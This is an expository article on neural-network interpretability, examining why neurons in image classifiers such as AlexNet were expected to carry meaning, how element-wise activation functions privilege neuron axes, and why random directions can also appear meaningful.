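# Why neurons in image classifiers were expected to carry meaning, and what that expectation does to the evidence

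## Neurons, channels and directions in an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each entry in a fixed list of categories, such as "Pomeranian" or "tennis ball". Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been neural networks, which calculate these probabilities through many steps of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, used in those steps. The change came with AlexNet, a network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues that won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) give its error rate as 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up, and complain that there was little insight into how such networks worked.

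Interpretability research tries to find out what the numbers inside a network represent. In image classifiers, it began with single neurons. Researchers gathered the pictures that most activated a neuron, looked for a common subject, such as dogs or lamps, and named the neuron after it. Neurons may not be the right things to name, because the same numbers can be described in infinitely many other ways, each using mixtures of neurons. The usual argument for preferring neurons is that the network applies its activation function to each one separately.

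### From pixels to an activation vector

A network is made of layers. Each neuron multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. In most image classifiers of the 2010s, this function is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0).

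*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through a toy layer of three neurons without biases. The previous layer supplies 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The second neuron's output is 1.57. The third has only negative weights, and its sum is about −3.02, so ReLU sets its output to 0. The three outputs, (0.67, 1.57, 0), are the layer's activation vector for this input. A different picture gives a different vector from the same weights. In a plain chain of layers, the later layers receive information about the picture only through this vector, which is why people look for meaning in it.

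A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole picture, on the assumption that an edge detector useful in one corner is useful in another. Sharing weights in this way greatly reduces the number of parameters. *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the notes to Stanford's CS231n course, gives the figures for AlexNet. AlexNet's first layer has 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 neurons, each connected to an 11 × 11 patch of the picture in three colours, which takes 363 weights and a bias. If every neuron had its own weights and bias, the layer would need more than 105 million parameters. With shared weights it needs only 96 filters, which have 34,848 weights and 96 biases in total. Each filter produces a 55 × 55 map of its responses, called a channel.

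*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, uses "neuron" for a single position in one channel's map, while Feucht and Bau, who note the disagreement over the term, use it for the whole filter. Counting the whole channel as one neuron suits the question of meaning better because all 3,025 positions in the map share the same weights, so a pattern that activates one position will activate another if it appears in the corresponding part of the picture. The activation vector at each position has one entry per channel, which makes 96 entries in AlexNet's first layer and 256 in its fifth. To rank whole pictures, researchers usually take a channel's highest or average value over all positions.

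### Directions and rotations

In a layer with only two neurons, each picture produces two numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a sheet of graph paper with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical. The sheet is the layer's activation space, and each point on it is an activation vector. A layer with 256 neurons has an activation space defined the same way, but with 256 dimensions.

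A direction is an arrow of length 1 in this space. Its activation on a picture is its dot product with the activation vector, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. If a picture's activation vector is (3, 4), the arrow (1, 0) yields 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3, the activation of neuron 1, and (0, 1) yields 4, the activation of neuron 2. The arrow (0.6, 0.8) mixes both neurons and yields 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Each neuron is therefore also a direction, one whose only non-zero entry is 1. Fixing the length at 1 does not affect how pictures rank, since an arrow twice as long would double every activation. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 neurons and infinitely many directions, nearly all of which mix all 256 neurons.

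A rotation replaces all the axes at once. Swap the two neuron axes for the perpendicular pair v = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (−0.8, 0.6), and three example pictures get new coordinates:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Direction v | Direction w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | −3.2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The rotation loses no information. A and B are √17, or about 4.12, apart in either pair of columns, and one can recover the neuron values from the v and w columns. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) point out in *Network Dissection* that if the next step of the network first undoes the rotation, the altered network gives exactly the same answers as the original.

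The rotation does change which pictures come out on top. Neuron 1 is most active on B, while w is most active on C. Someone who names axes after their top images, the images in a dataset on which a neuron or direction is most active, could thus arrive at different names for two networks that behave identically. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write the procedure out. Let φ(x) be the activation vector for image x, and I a set of images that the network did not train on. The top image for neuron i is then

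arg max over x in I of ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩,

where eᵢ has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. For any other direction, put v where eᵢ stands. The formula works just as well, and it contains nothing that favours neurons.

### What "this neuron means dog" asserts

Suppose the images that most strongly activate a neuron all show dogs. To say that the neuron means "dog" is to claim that it responds to dogs, that it responds to little else, and that the network uses its activation as a sign of a dog when it classifies an image. These three claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

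Top images mostly provide evidence about whether the neuron responds to dogs, and even that evidence is weaker than it seems, because nine photographs of dogs don't show how the neuron responds to other dogs. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) found six lamp detectors in one layer, each tuned to a particular type of lamp, so any one of them may well fail to respond to most lamps.

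It is harder to establish whether a neuron responds to little else, because a handful of pictures can have several things in common. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron in the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet for which an optimised image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers optimised several images that also had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but the fur texture remained. The photographs that most excited the neuron were consistent with a response to fur texture, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Zeiler and Fergus had the opposite problem with a channel whose top photographs seemed to have nothing in common. Their method showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things. One in GoogLeNet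 responds strongly to cats, foxes and car bodies.

Pictures of what excites a neuron do not show whether the network uses that neuron to classify images. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the activity of the strongest channel in the fifth layer along with the classifier's output. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face lowered both the channel's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian", and the top label switched to "tennis ball". In a picture with several objects, however, the strongest channel responded to faces, while the probability of the correct label depended on the dog. A channel can therefore respond strongly to something in the picture and still matter little to the classification. The Pomeranian result does not prove that the network used the channel either, because covering the face changes many channels at once.

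Setting only one channel to zero is a cleaner test. Feucht and Bau describe one such experiment on a scene classifier, in which removing a "snow" unit lowered accuracy on the category "ski resort" by 9–10%. This is good evidence that the network relied on the unit to recognize ski resorts, but it doesn't show whether the unit responds to anything besides snow.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give the fullest list of checks, and they applied all seven to neurons that detect curves. Four checks test what the neuron responds to, using optimised images, photographs from the dataset, artificial drawings of curves, and photographs rotated step by step to see whether the detector for the next orientation takes over. The other three examine the weights to see how earlier neurons combine to produce the response, whether later neurons for circles and spirals use it as expected,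 and whether weights set by hand can reproduce it. Even after all seven checks, Olah and colleagues do not rule out that some rare second kind of picture also excites the neuron.

### How the reading of single neurons began

Neuroscientists were interpreting the responses of single cells long before this. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) recalls that Jerome Lettvin and co-workers announced in 1959 that five classes of cell in the frog's retina each responded to a different pattern. Barlow admits he doubted this at first. In *Single Units and Sensation*, Barlow (1972) summarized a cell-by-cell view of perception in five "dogmas". One of them is that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.

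Computer vision had its own reason to expect individual units to carry meaning. Before deep networks took over, engineers designed features by hand, such as a histogram that counts the pixels of each colour, or a measure of how brightness changes from point to point. Anyone could inspect one coordinate and say what in the picture it measured. Szegedy and colleagues see the same reasoning in the later practice of treating a hidden unit as a meaningful feature. The analogy is flawed because nobody assigns a meaning to a channel of a trained network, as an engineer does when making one coordinate of a colour histogram stand for red.

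Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, turned the inspection of units into a method. They were not satisfied with top images from a dataset: it was unclear how many to keep, what these had in common, and which part of each had caused the response. So they looked for the best possible input instead,

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h(x) is the activation of the unit and ρ a fixed overall size for the input. The name for this is activation maximisation. Start from random pixels, compute how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation, move all pixels the way that raises it, rescale to size ρ, and repeat until the activation stops growing. Without the rescaling, the search could raise the activation just by making the pixel values more extreme.

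On handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural photographs, most of nine random starts of the search led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit. Erhan and colleagues concluded that, "perhaps counter-intuitively", individual units could be interpreted. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that it mostly excited its own. This check compares neurons only with other neurons, so it does not show whether a mixture of neurons would have done equally well. On 20 × 20 patches, however, the search no longer settled on a single pattern.

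The result that made single neurons famous came from a network trained to reconstruct images, not to classify them. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. The work was partly inspired by the conjecture that the brain contains "grandmother neurons", cells specific to one kind of object or even one person. They tested every neuron as a face detector on 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces, trying 20 thresholds for each neuron and keeping the best. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time.

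Choosing the best of many neurons inflates its score, so Le and colleagues ran a comparison that controls for this. Before training, the best neuron in the same network reached only 67.0% accuracy, so selection alone added about two points. When they retrained the network without images in which software had found a face, the best neuron fell to 72.5%, so training on faces clearly produced the detector. Other neurons detected human bodies and cat faces with about 77% and 75% accuracy. These results are strong evidence that the face neuron responds to faces, but weaker evidence that it responds to little else, since it was still wrong on almost one image in five.

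Zeiler and Fergus applied the approach to a classifier trained on ImageNet. For randomly selected channels in each layer, they showed the nine strongest responses, each beside a projection back to the pixels that highlighted the structure causing the response. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards.

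In all of this work the researchers had judged the pictures themselves, but Zhou and colleagues paid outside workers to do it. They trained a network with AlexNet's design on 2.4 million pictures, labelled with 205 kinds of scene but not with the objects in them. They then showed the workers the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each unit. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit, and placed the theme in one of six groups ranging from simple colours to whole scenes. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted its theme. In each layer, around 60% of units had a precision above 75%.

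Of the 256 units in the scene network's last convolutional stage, 115 did not detect objects. Of the other 141, 15 detected buildings and nine detected people. In a network with the same architecture trained on ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds, 15 units detected dogs. The number of units in the scene network that detected each object correlated more strongly with how useful the object is for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it is (0.54). That fits the idea that the network uses these units, though a correlation across object types cannot show that it uses any particular one. The workers labelled only units, so there was no way to tell what share of arbitrary directions would have passed the same test.

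Later work on neurons usually traces its history to these studies. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which returns to single neurons in a language model, still starts its history with the face neuron. But each of the earlier studies examined a layer along its neuron axes because those axes were readily available. Bau and colleagues offered two possible explanations for why the neurons seemed meaningful. Recognisable concepts may lie along most directions in activation space, in which case neurons are no more meaningful than other directions. Szegedy and colleagues had already drawn that conclusion after reporting that random directions look just as meaningful. Alternatively, training may favour the neuron axes in particular. It is unclear why it would, since rotating the activation space preserves all distances and information, and the classifier gives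 the same answers once the next step undoes the rotation.

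## Why an element-wise activation function favours the neuron axes

A rotation of the activation space does no harm as long as the next step can undo it. The next step always can if the rotation comes after the activation function. But a layer's own weights come before its activation function, so training cannot turn the layer into just any rotated version of itself. In the earlier example, direction w had the value −3.2 on picture B, and no ReLU neuron can output a negative number. The usual argument for preferring neurons builds on this restriction. It has four premises:

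1. In a network without activation functions, the next layer's weights can undo any rotation, so no axis is special.
2. An element-wise activation function acts on each neuron separately, and the next weights can then no longer undo most rotations.
3. If a feature needs a threshold of its own, the cheapest place for it is therefore a neuron axis.
4. Training tends to find cheap arrangements.

A feature here is a property of the picture, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that the network represents. If all four premises hold, features should lie on neuron axes more often than on other directions. Premises 1 and 2 are mathematical results. Premise 3 holds only under certain conditions, and premise 4 is a claim about what training does in practice.

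### Without activation functions, no axis is special

When two layers have no activation function between them, the first turns its input x into h = W₁x + b₁, and the second turns h into y = W₂h + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights and b₁ and b₂ the biases. For any rotation R, replacing W₁ with RW₁, b₁ with Rb₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹ leaves y unchanged. The first layer now outputs Rh, and the second computes W₂R⁻¹Rh + b₂, which equals y because R⁻¹ reverses the rotation.

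Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes twice neuron 1 minus neuron 2. For the three pictures in the earlier table, the result is 2 on A, 8 on B and −2 on C. If the neuron receives the rotated values v and w instead, the weights 0.4 and −2.2 produce the same results, so training for accuracy favours neither version. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, doesn't favour either version, because 2² + (−1)² and 0.4² + (−2.2)² both equal 5.

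Real classifiers are not purely linear, because a chain of linear layers can do no more than a single linear layer. But the linear case shows that the weights alone do not create a preference for the neuron axes. Any such preference must come from the activation function or from some other part of the design or training, such as the optimiser.

### ReLU blocks almost every rotation

Picture B has the activations (4, 0), which the rotation turns into (2.4, −3.2). Applying ReLU at this point replaces −3.2 with 0, and rotating back gives (1.44, 1.92). Neuron 1's activation has fallen by almost two-thirds, and neuron 2's has risen from 0 to 1.92.

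*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes of basis can pass through an activation function σ. A change A passes through if some invertible change B satisfies σ(Ah) = Bσ(h) for every vector h. The next layer can then undo B, so the network's outputs stay the same. For ReLU, the only changes that pass through are reordering the neurons and multiplying each one by a positive number.

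Two neurons are enough to see why. Suppose a new neuron mixes the old sums x₁ and x₂ before ReLU, with weights p and q. For the change to pass through, there must be fixed numbers r and s such that

ReLU(px₁ + qx₂) = r · ReLU(x₁) + s · ReLU(x₂)

for all x₁ and x₂. Plotted as a surface over the plane, the left side has a crease along the line px₁ + qx₂ = 0. The right side can have creases only along x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. If p and q are both non-zero, the left side's crease runs at a slant and the two sides cannot match. So each new neuron must copy one old neuron, up to a factor. That factor must be positive, because a negative one would make the new neuron active just where the old one is silent.

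Godfrey and colleagues prove this by comparing slopes, for any number of neurons and almost any non-linear activation function. For this result, the functions differ only in which rescalings they permit. Leaky ReLU shrinks negative sums instead of replacing them with zero, the sigmoid and tanh map every sum into a fixed range, and GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU.

| Activation function | Changes of basis that pass through |
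|---|---|
| None | Every invertible change, including all rotations |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling |
| tanh | Reordering and changes of sign |
| Sigmoid, GELU | Reordering only |

The entry for tanh comes from *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), which treats the general result as classical and traces it to Sussmann's 1992 work.

A rotation preserves lengths, so the only rotations that pass through ReLU are reorderings, which leave the same neurons with the same top images. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change its top images either, but it can change those of a mixture. If we multiply neuron 1 by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the classifier's answers don't change, and neuron 1 is still most active on picture B. But the top picture for direction v switches from A to B, because v now yields 21.2 on A and 24 on B. How a fixed mixture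 ranks pictures therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for each neuron. Godfrey and colleagues prove more generally that if all the permitted changes preserve a finite set of directions, that set consists of neuron axes and their opposites. The activation function alone therefore picks out the neuron axes.

They also tested the result on a small, trained five-layer classifier. They applied a random change just before the ReLU of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The lasting loss of accuracy was significantly smaller when the change was a reordering and rescaling than when it was a random rotation. Brown, Vyas and Bansal likewise report in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that later layers cannot invert arbitrary rotations in trained networks, although they could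 in linear ones.

These tests rotated networks that had already learned to work without the rotation. If a network had mixed its features from the start, training might have adjusted its earlier weights to avoid the damage. The argument that features belong on the axes therefore also requires a reason why mixing them would be a disadvantage.

### The price of mixing two features

One reason is that many features need a threshold. A neuron that detects dogs adds up evidence such as fur texture and the shape of a snout, some of which can appear without a dog. Suppose a shaggy rug supplies evidence of 0.3 and a real dog 0.9. With a bias of −0.5, the neuron outputs 0 for the rug and 0.4 for the dog, so later layers don't receive the false signal. If the same neuron also added up evidence for balls, a rug at 0.3 and a round lamp at 0.3 would total 0.6, and the neuron would output 0.1 in a room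 with neither a dog nor a ball.

Other neurons cannot correct the mistake exactly. The output that the later layers need, ReLU(dog evidence − 0.5), has its only crease where the dog evidence equals 0.5. A weighted sum of ReLU neurons can have creases only where its neurons do, so an exact copy needs at least one neuron whose input depends on the dog evidence alone. Neurons that mix dogs with balls can come close, but only in large numbers. The feature therefore needs the fewest neurons when it lies on an axis, where a single neuron can compute the output exactly.

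Mixing can be costly even without a threshold above zero. Let a and b be two features, each either present (1) or absent (0). On the neuron axes, ReLU leaves all four combinations as they are. Rotate the features by 45 degrees, so that the first neuron receives (a − b)/√2 and the second (a + b)/√2. Then apply ReLU and rotate back:

| Features (a, b) | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Rotated back | Different readout |
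|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

Rotating the output back turns feature b on its own into half of each feature. But the next layer can use any weights it likes. If the two outputs are p and q, reading a as √2·p and b as √2·(q − p) gives the last column, which is right whenever at most one feature is present. When both are present, these weights give 0 for a and 2 for b. No other weights would do better, because the output for both features, (0, 1.41), is exactly twice the output for b alone. Any weighted sum that gives 0 for b alone also gives 0 for the pair, so it cannot detect a when both are present.

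A further threshold can repair part of this. The four outputs still differ from one another, and a neuron in the next layer that computes ReLU(√2·p + √2·q − 1) recovers a correctly in all four cases, but it uses its one threshold to undo the mixture. This stops working if the features vary in strength. The inputs (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6) both leave ReLU as (0, 0.71), so no later layer can distinguish them.

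The minus sign in (a − b)/√2 caused the damage, and any two perpendicular directions that share a neuron must include a negative entry. Two directions are perpendicular when their dot product is zero. If neither has a negative entry, every term in the dot product is zero or more, so the total can be zero only if no neuron appears in both directions. If a layer has as many features as neurons, all on perpendicular directions without negative entries, each feature must therefore have exactly one neuron to itself. This conclusion does not apply to features on directions that are not perpendicular, and a layer that represents more features than it has neurons has to use such directions.

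### When mixing costs nothing

The table also shows where the argument is weak, since the different readout fails only in the last row. If a and b never occur together, it works perfectly at any strength, and nothing pushes the features towards the axes. In a convolutional layer, "together" means at the same position in the picture, since each position has its own activation vector. A cat's face and a car body rarely occupy the same patch, so a network can mix them with few errors. Fur and ears often do, so mixing them causes more errors.

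For ReLU to favour the neuron axes, the features must also sometimes occur separately. If b never appears without a, the case in the third row of the table never occurs, so (a − b)/√2 is never negative and ReLU does not change the rotated values. The pressure towards the axes is greatest when features occur in all combinations.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) saw a related effect in tiny networks trained on artificial features. With four features and two dimensions, features that always occurred together ended up at right angles, while those that never did ended up on opposite sides of the same line, where they interfere with each other. These networks had no activation function on the layer in question, so the result concerns which features stay separate, not whether they lie on neuron axes. It suggests that training is sensitive to which features occur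 together.

A bias can also keep ReLU from losing information. In the 45-degree example, adding 0.71 to the first neuron's input keeps it from falling below zero, so ReLU changes nothing. The next layer can then subtract the 0.71 and rotate back, recovering all four combinations correctly. Because ReLU has no effect, the layer it follows is linear in practice, and premise 1 applies again.

Small networks do take this route. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with a ReLU hidden layer to reproduce its own inputs, a task that the ReLU only hinders. When the hidden layer had biases, training made them all positive, which moved the neurons into the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged. Without biases but with enough features, the network imitated a bias by averaging over many features.

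An image classifier cannot do this throughout, because it needs its non-linear steps. Godfrey and colleagues trained a small classifier with leaky ReLU on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and varied how much the function shrank negative sums. When it multiplied them by 0.1, accuracy was 89.4%. At a factor of 0.9, accuracy was 73.0%, and at 1, where the network is linear, it was only 41.8%. The drop shows that the classifier relies heavily on non-linearity somewhere in the network, but not that any particular feature depends on it. Some features may well pass through a layer in its linear range.

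Using a bias to keep ReLU from clipping may also make activations larger. In the 45-degree example, if all four combinations are equally common, the squared activations of the two neurons add up to an average of 1 on the neuron axes and 1.5 with the rotation and the bias. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) proves a version of this for a simplified model of the brain, in which activity cannot be negative and uses energy. Neurons that mix factors need larger biases to stay above zero, so the code that uses the least energy gives each neuron a single factor. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) extends the result to factors that are not statistically independent, and gives the exact conditions under which each neuron carries at most one factor.

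It is uncertain how far this applies to image classifiers, because their training doesn't usually penalise activity directly. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* treats ReLU as the counterpart of the requirement that activity be nonnegative, and weight decay as a counterpart of the energy penalty. However, weight decay penalises large weights rather than activity, so it discourages a large bias only indirectly, and only if it is applied to biases.

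Premise 3 therefore holds only if the activation function does something useful to the feature and the feature is sometimes present at the same time as others it might share neurons with. For example, a network can compute the absolute value with two ReLU neurons, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A linear layer cannot compute it, so shifting the neurons into their linear range would not work. When Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this task with features that were often present, each neuron ended up representing a single feature.

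### Whether training finds the cheap arrangement

Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The correction for a neuron's incoming weights passes back through the activation function, so if a ReLU neuron outputs zero on a picture, those weights get no correction from that picture. The neuron axes therefore matter during training as well as in the finished network. But gradient descent can settle on an arrangement that is good but not the best. Elhage and colleagues had this problem even in networks with five hidden neurons, so they trained 1,000 networks at each setting and showed the one with the lowest error, though the typical solutions were often similar.

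If training always reached the same best arrangement, two classifiers of the same design that started from different random weights should match once their neurons were reordered and rescaled. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by connecting the early layers of one large classifier to the later layers of another. When the connection could apply any linear mixture, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale neurons, the combined network lost less than about 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one layer. Reordering and rescaling therefore explain much of the difference between the two networks, but not all of it. Brown and colleagues similarly found that even very wide networks do not converge on a single basis.

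The leftover mismatch could arise because the networks represent the same features along different directions, or because they learned partly different features, each on its own neuron. Only the first would count against premise 4. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) provides more direct evidence by changing the activation function. It found that activations in small networks clustered around the axes the function used, even where these were not the neuron axes.

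By this argument, a neuron is more likely than an arbitrary direction to carry a meaning, but a given neuron may still have none. Some features need no threshold, some never occur together with others, and training may stop before it reaches the most efficient arrangement. A layer that has to represent more features than it has neurons also cannot give each feature its own axis.

### Privileged bases

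*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term *privileged basis* for a set of axes that some part of a network's architecture encourages features to align with, and gave an activation function like ReLU as an example of such a part. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that such a function "breaks the symmetry" between the neuron axes and all other axes.

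The term "privileged basis" covers two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the network's operations treat the neuron axes differently from other directions, which follows from premise 2. The second is that features tend to lie on those axes, which also depends on premises 3 and 4. Black, Sharkey and colleagues therefore call the second claim a hypothesis, and argue that it has not held in many cases. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues regard a privileged basis as the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, and usually reserve the word "neuron" for axes in such a basis.

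Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a neural network to a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program's instructions and the activations to its memory, so a neuron with a clear meaning is like a variable. To understand a program without its source code, one has to work out what each location in memory stands for, because a line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless until one knows what x and y are. The weights are just as hard to understand if nobody knows how to divide the activations into variables.

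The comparison with computer memory also suggests why variables might line up with neurons. Processors have operations that act on whole bytes, so it is more efficient to store each piece of information in its own bytes than to scatter its bits across memory. Olah argues that activation functions favour neurons in much the same way. Programmers also keep memory tidy so that they can follow their own work, but that reason does not apply to training. Olah accepts that many polysemantic neurons do not fit the pattern.

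The argument applies only to spaces where an element-wise function acts. It applies to the output of ReLU in a convolutional layer, which has one axis per channel. It also applies to the layers of ordinary neurons (called MLP layers) in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model, have no favoured axes when only linear steps surround them. The proof of premise 1 then applies directly, because we can multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and build M⁻¹ into the next weights without changing the output. So there is no reason to expect the seventh number in an embedding to mean anything. Researchers look for meaningful directions instead, for example by subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "woman" to get a direction for gender.

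The argument doesn't apply to the transformer's residual stream either. Every layer reads from this running sum and adds to it, but no element-wise activation function acts on the sum itself. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, along with all the weights that read from it or write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. This is a claim about the architecture. In practice, the stream's coordinates do differ from random directions, which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) provisionally attribute to the optimiser in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*.

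Image classifiers can also have a running sum. In a ResNet, a widely used design, each block of layers adds its output to the sum. The standard version applies ReLU after each addition, so the sum's neuron axes are privileged, unlike those of a transformer's residual stream. ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional classifier, has no activation function at that point, so the argument doesn't cover its running sum. Whether a neuron's axis is special therefore depends on where the neuron is in the network, not on whether the network classifies images or processes text.

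### The objection that the next layer can read any direction

The weights of a neuron in the next layer can point in any direction of the present layer's activation space, so the neuron can pick out any feature represented as a direction in a single step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) lists this among the main advantages of representing features that way. The feature does not have to lie on an axis for the neuron to pick it out.

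But the next layer receives only the output of the activation function. In the 45-degree example, the inputs (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6) produce the same vector after ReLU, so no choice of weights in the next layer can separate them. That layer can read any direction, which makes a rotation after ReLU harmless but doesn't help with a rotation before it, because ReLU acts on each neuron's sum separately.

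The objection is correct for features that need no threshold in the present layer. Suppose a layer has one neuron for floppy ears and another for golden fur, and a neuron in the next layer adds the two to detect golden retrievers. The sum of ears and fur is a meaningful direction in the first layer, even though it isn't aligned with any neuron axis there. If the neuron in the next layer applies a threshold to that sum, the retriever feature has its own axis in that layer.

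In this way, every meaningful neuron in the next layer defines a meaningful direction in the current one, or several in a convolutional network, one for each position its filter covers. The argument from activation functions therefore gives a reason to expect neurons to be more meaningful than random directions, but not more meaningful than all other directions. Later neurons define a limited number of directions, and a random direction is unlikely to be close to any given one of them. In a layer of 256 neurons, the dot product between a random unit vector and a fixed one is typically about 0.06 in size, compared with 1 for identical vectors.

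## Why a random direction can also look meaningful

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated random directions in a layer, and saw rows of pictures that seemed to belong together. Those images should look unrelated if the layer has a limited number of meaningful directions and a random direction is close to none of them. Two of the researchers, Dumitru Erhan and Rob Fergus, had interpreted single neurons in earlier studies they co-wrote.

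### Neurons and random directions side by side

Szegedy and colleagues ranked images by ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩ for a neuron i and by ⟨φ(x), v⟩ for a random direction v, where φ(x) is the activation vector for image x. They printed several of the highest-scoring images for each in a row. They did this first with a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, using images held out from training, and then with AlexNet and the ImageNet validation images. For each network they showed four rows from neurons and four from random directions, each with a caption naming what the images shared.

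In AlexNet, the images for one neuron showed white flowers, and those for another showed round green or yellow objects. The images for one random direction showed white dogs, and those for another showed dogs with brown heads. The MNIST captions described pen strokes. Some captions needed an "or", such as a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom, and this happened for both a neuron and a random direction.

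Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neuron axes are no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer, and that "the space, rather than the individual units" contains the semantic information. Researchers still cite this result as evidence against a privileged basis. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) do so in *Probing the Probes*, then look for concepts along arbitrary directions.

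The only evidence was the rows themselves. Szegedy and colleagues did not report asking anyone to judge the rows without knowing which came from neurons. They gave no score for how coherent a row was and did not name the layer. Even if the eight rows from random directions were a fair sample, all eight would look coherent about 6% of the time if only 70% of random directions did. The figures therefore don't rule out that neurons look coherent considerably more often than random directions. They also show only the top-ranked images for each neuron or direction, and Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis does not explain how the network behaves on other inputs.

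The rows show that a random direction can have coherent top images. This can happen in at least two ways even when the direction doesn't represent any feature. Szegedy and colleagues did not test what made the rows coherent, so neither explanation is their finding.

### A few extreme activations can decide the list

A random direction in a layer of 256 neurons is a list of 256 numbers drawn from a bell curve, each divided by the length of the whole vector. The squares of the entries add up to 1, so the average square is 1/256. Ignoring sign, a typical entry is about 1/16, or 0.06, and the largest is usually near 0.2. The neuron with the largest entry therefore accounts for only about 4% of the direction's squared length.

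A single neuron with a small weight can still determine which images activate a random direction most. Suppose that on ordinary pictures the 256 neurons vary independently around their averages, each with a standard deviation of 1. One neuron detects dogs' snouts, and on ten of 50,000 pictures it reaches 50. A random direction gives this neuron a weight of 0.2. On ordinary pictures the direction also has a standard deviation of 1, because its squared weights add up to 1. If its activations follow a bell curve, its highest activation on an ordinary picture is only about 4.2. The ten snout pictures get 0.2 × 50 = 10 from the snout neuron alone, so they fill the top nine places, and a viewer would say that the direction means "snout".

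This happens only when the weight is unusually large. At the typical weight of 1/16, the snout neuron adds only 3.1, and its pictures take about three of the top nine places. At a negative weight, they fall to the bottom of the list. The snout pictures would fill most of the top nine for only about 11% of random directions, so one extreme neuron could not explain why every row in the figures looked coherent.

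If every neuron has its own ten extreme pictures, one neuron's pictures can dominate the list of top-scoring pictures for any random direction. The largest positive weight is typically about 0.18, which gives that neuron's pictures a score of 8.8. The next two neurons' pictures score about 7.8 and 7.2. The remaining neurons shift each score up or down by about 1, so the first neuron supplies roughly half of the top nine pictures and the next few supply most of the rest. A viewer who sees five snouts, two flowers and two unrelated pictures might still caption the row "snouts", or "snouts or flowers".

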